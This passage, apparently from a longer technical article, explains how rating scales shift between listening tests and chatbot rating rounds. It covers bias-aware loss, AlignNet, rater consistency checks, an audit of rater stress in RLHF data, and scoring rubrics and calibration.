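1. Every test starts with b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, which makes the first stage the same as ordinary training.
2. The network trains until its predictions reach a minimum correlation with the listeners' scores. Before that, the predictions are too poor to reveal anything about the tests.
3. The method then takes each test separately and fits a straight line from the network's predictions to the listeners' scores. The line gives that test's new b₀ and b₁.
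4. The network makes another pass through all the data using these new values, and the method fits the lines again. This repeats until training ends.

The method works if the network's predictions average out the differences between tests. A test with harsh listeners will then have scores below the predictions, and the line fitted to that test will account for the gap.

With a separate line for every test, nothing ties the predictions to the original scale. The network could predict 13 for a recording that deserves a 3, and the lines could subtract the extra 10. The recordings would still be in the right order, but the numbers would mean little. Mittag and colleagues therefore suggest keeping b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1 for one trusted test, which puts all the predictions on that test's scale.

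To check the method, they added different amounts of noise to 400 speech recordings and used a formula to give each one a true score. They divided 320 of the recordings into four training sets, distorted the scores in three of them, and kept the other 80 for testing. Without the distortions, the network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true scores. The distortions lowered this to 0.77, and bias-aware loss raised it to 0.93.

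The distortions were deliberately extreme, so the gain may be larger than developers would normally see. The test was also easy because all four sets used the same range of noise, so a lower average score in one set was almost entirely due to the distortion.

Shifting standards are harder to correct across successive training rounds, because the outputs also improve. In the ten-point example, a network that predicts the true qualities of the second-round outputs fits the scores perfectly if that round's line subtracts 1. A network that predicts the stricter raters' scores fits just as well with no correction. As with pooled comparisons, only what the old and new outputs have in common can show which network is right. Noisy speech recordings have enough in common, because a recording with a given amount of noise should get the same prediction in any test, but chatbot answers in a completely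 new style may share too little with the old ones.

### AlignNet

Pieper and Voran developed another method for combining listening tests. They report an extreme case of the range effect, in which the same synthetic recording scored from 1.8 to 4.5 in five tests that differed only in what else listeners heard.

The AlignNet system has two parts. The larger part scores every recording without using any information about which test it came from. The smaller part, the Aligner, uses a label for the test to convert this score to that test's scale. The conversion it learns can be a curve instead of a straight line. One test with a wide range of quality serves as the reference, and the Aligner leaves that test's scores unchanged.

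Pieper and Voran first train the larger part on the reference test alone, so that it learns to judge recordings before it meets conflicting scores. They then train both parts on all the tests. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for recordings that they had kept out of training:

| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on everything | 0.77 | 0.88 |
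| Bias-aware loss | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Reference test first, then everything | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| The same with the Aligner | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Much of the improvement came from starting with a single test, which doesn't correct for the scales. The Aligner helped further with the smaller datasets but didn't change the overall figure for the larger ones.

The recordings used to check AlignNet came from the same listening tests as the training data, so the Aligner had already learned how those listeners used the scale. A developer usually wants to score outputs from a new system, which were not part of any earlier test. Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024) examined this harder case in *MOS-Bench* by training models on up to eight datasets and evaluating them on 17 test sets, many from other sources. Simply pooling the datasets gave better and more robust results than AlignNet, and the variety of the training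 data seemed to matter as well as the quantity.

The different scales could still be harmful. The datasets covered several languages and many kinds of distortion, and the added variety may have helped more than the conflicting scores hurt. Pooling two rounds of chatbot ratings adds less variety, so the conflicting scores may do more harm.

### Checking the raters' consistency

For language models, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people's ratings are stable before training on them. They describe four checks, which ask whether a rater gives similar judgements

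- to the same item at different times
- to two wordings of the same request
- to the same pair of answers in the opposite order
- to different items that involve the same values

They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. In 136 of the 683 cases (20%) where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

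The second check used a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts made essentially the same request, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Only the repeated ratings might reflect the kinds of context that shift a reference point. The person who scored the same greeting 10 and 100 may have given the 10 just after reading a very good reply and the 100 just after a very bad one, or may have moved the slider carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't analyse what people had seen just before each rating. The other result concerns the wording of the item itself and involves ratings of prompts instead of model answers. None of their main experiments changed the neighbouring outputs or the range of quality.

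A developer who repeats items to look for a shift in standards should check the direction of the changes as well as their size. If half of the repeated answers gain 20 points and half lose 20, the raters are inconsistent but no stricter on average. If nearly all of them lose 10 points, the standard has probably risen. A rule that counts only differences of at least 15 points would flag the first case and miss the second.

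Removing inconsistent raters can shift the standard. In the harmfulness data, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so a developer who kept only them would have a stricter group. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### An audit of working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for a different kind of shift. Its hypothesis is that raters who work under sustained stress, for example after reading a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. It contains no data from raters.

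The proposal includes a simple model of how such a shift would affect the data:

observed preference = p + f × δ

Here p is the proportion of raters who would normally choose an answer, f is the share of judgements made under stress, and δ is the change that stress causes. If raters would normally split evenly between two answers, and stress raises the preference for the more supportive one by 15 percentage points in a fifth of judgements, the observed preference for it is 53%. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but does not bring it back to 50%. The same calculation applies to any influence that pushes raters in one direction, including the range of the batch.

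The audit would look for preferences that drift during a session or over several months, especially on distressing topics, and for sudden changes when a company revised its instructions or its policies for contractors. If the labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker.

Companies rarely publish the information about raters that this requires. The proposed pilot study would instead measure emotional language in the outputs of three versions of a public model. The study could test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that stress had changed anyone's ratings.

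### Whether detailed rubrics help

A good rubric, or set of written scoring criteria, might stop raters from using the other outputs as their standard. For the wine-stain question, a rubric could give one point each for blotting, cold water, a little detergent, a test on a hidden patch and the absence of harmful advice. The fair answer would then get 4 out of 5 whether it came after three poor answers or three excellent ones. A criterion such as "clearly written" leaves more room for comparison because the rater still has to decide how clear is clear enough.

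Varadhan and colleagues tested a detailed scoresheet for rating speech. Listeners marked features such as mispronounced words, unnatural pauses and digital noise, then used these marks to work out an overall score. Scores varied less between listeners than in the usual test, though the task took longer. But listeners who agree can still share a bias, so the researchers would have needed to change the other voices in the test to find out whether the scoresheet kept the listeners' standard fixed.

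Experience with exams suggests that written criteria don't prevent drift, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define as a change in how raters interpret and use established criteria. To control drift, raters go through calibration. Wang and Pananjady describe one common form, in which graders occasionally get an essay with a known score and are told if their own score is too far off. Wang and Pananjady think this works well for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, because its graders see a great many essays and the general standard changes slowly. A chatbot can improve a lot between two rounds of rating, so its raters may have much less time to settle on a standard.

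Drift can still be small over several years in a well-run programme. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 study of school tests in which essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more generous on others. Together these changes moved students' final scores by less than one point, on scales of several hundred points. But final scores combine many questions, so they can hide a larger shift in one kind of judgement, and a reward model may learn from each judgement separately.

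Researchers could directly test whether a detailed rubric reduces contrast effects in ratings of chatbot answers by giving the rubric to some raters and only a general instruction to others. Half of each group would first see excellent answers and the other half poor ones, and then everyone would rate the same fair answers. If the rubric works, the difference in ratings between the two halves should be smaller among the raters who used it.

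Even a rubric that passed this test would need replacing as models improved. Once most answers to the wine-stain question earned all five points, raters could not give a better one a higher score. The developer would have to write a harder rubric and have people score some of the old answers with it, to link the two sets of scores.
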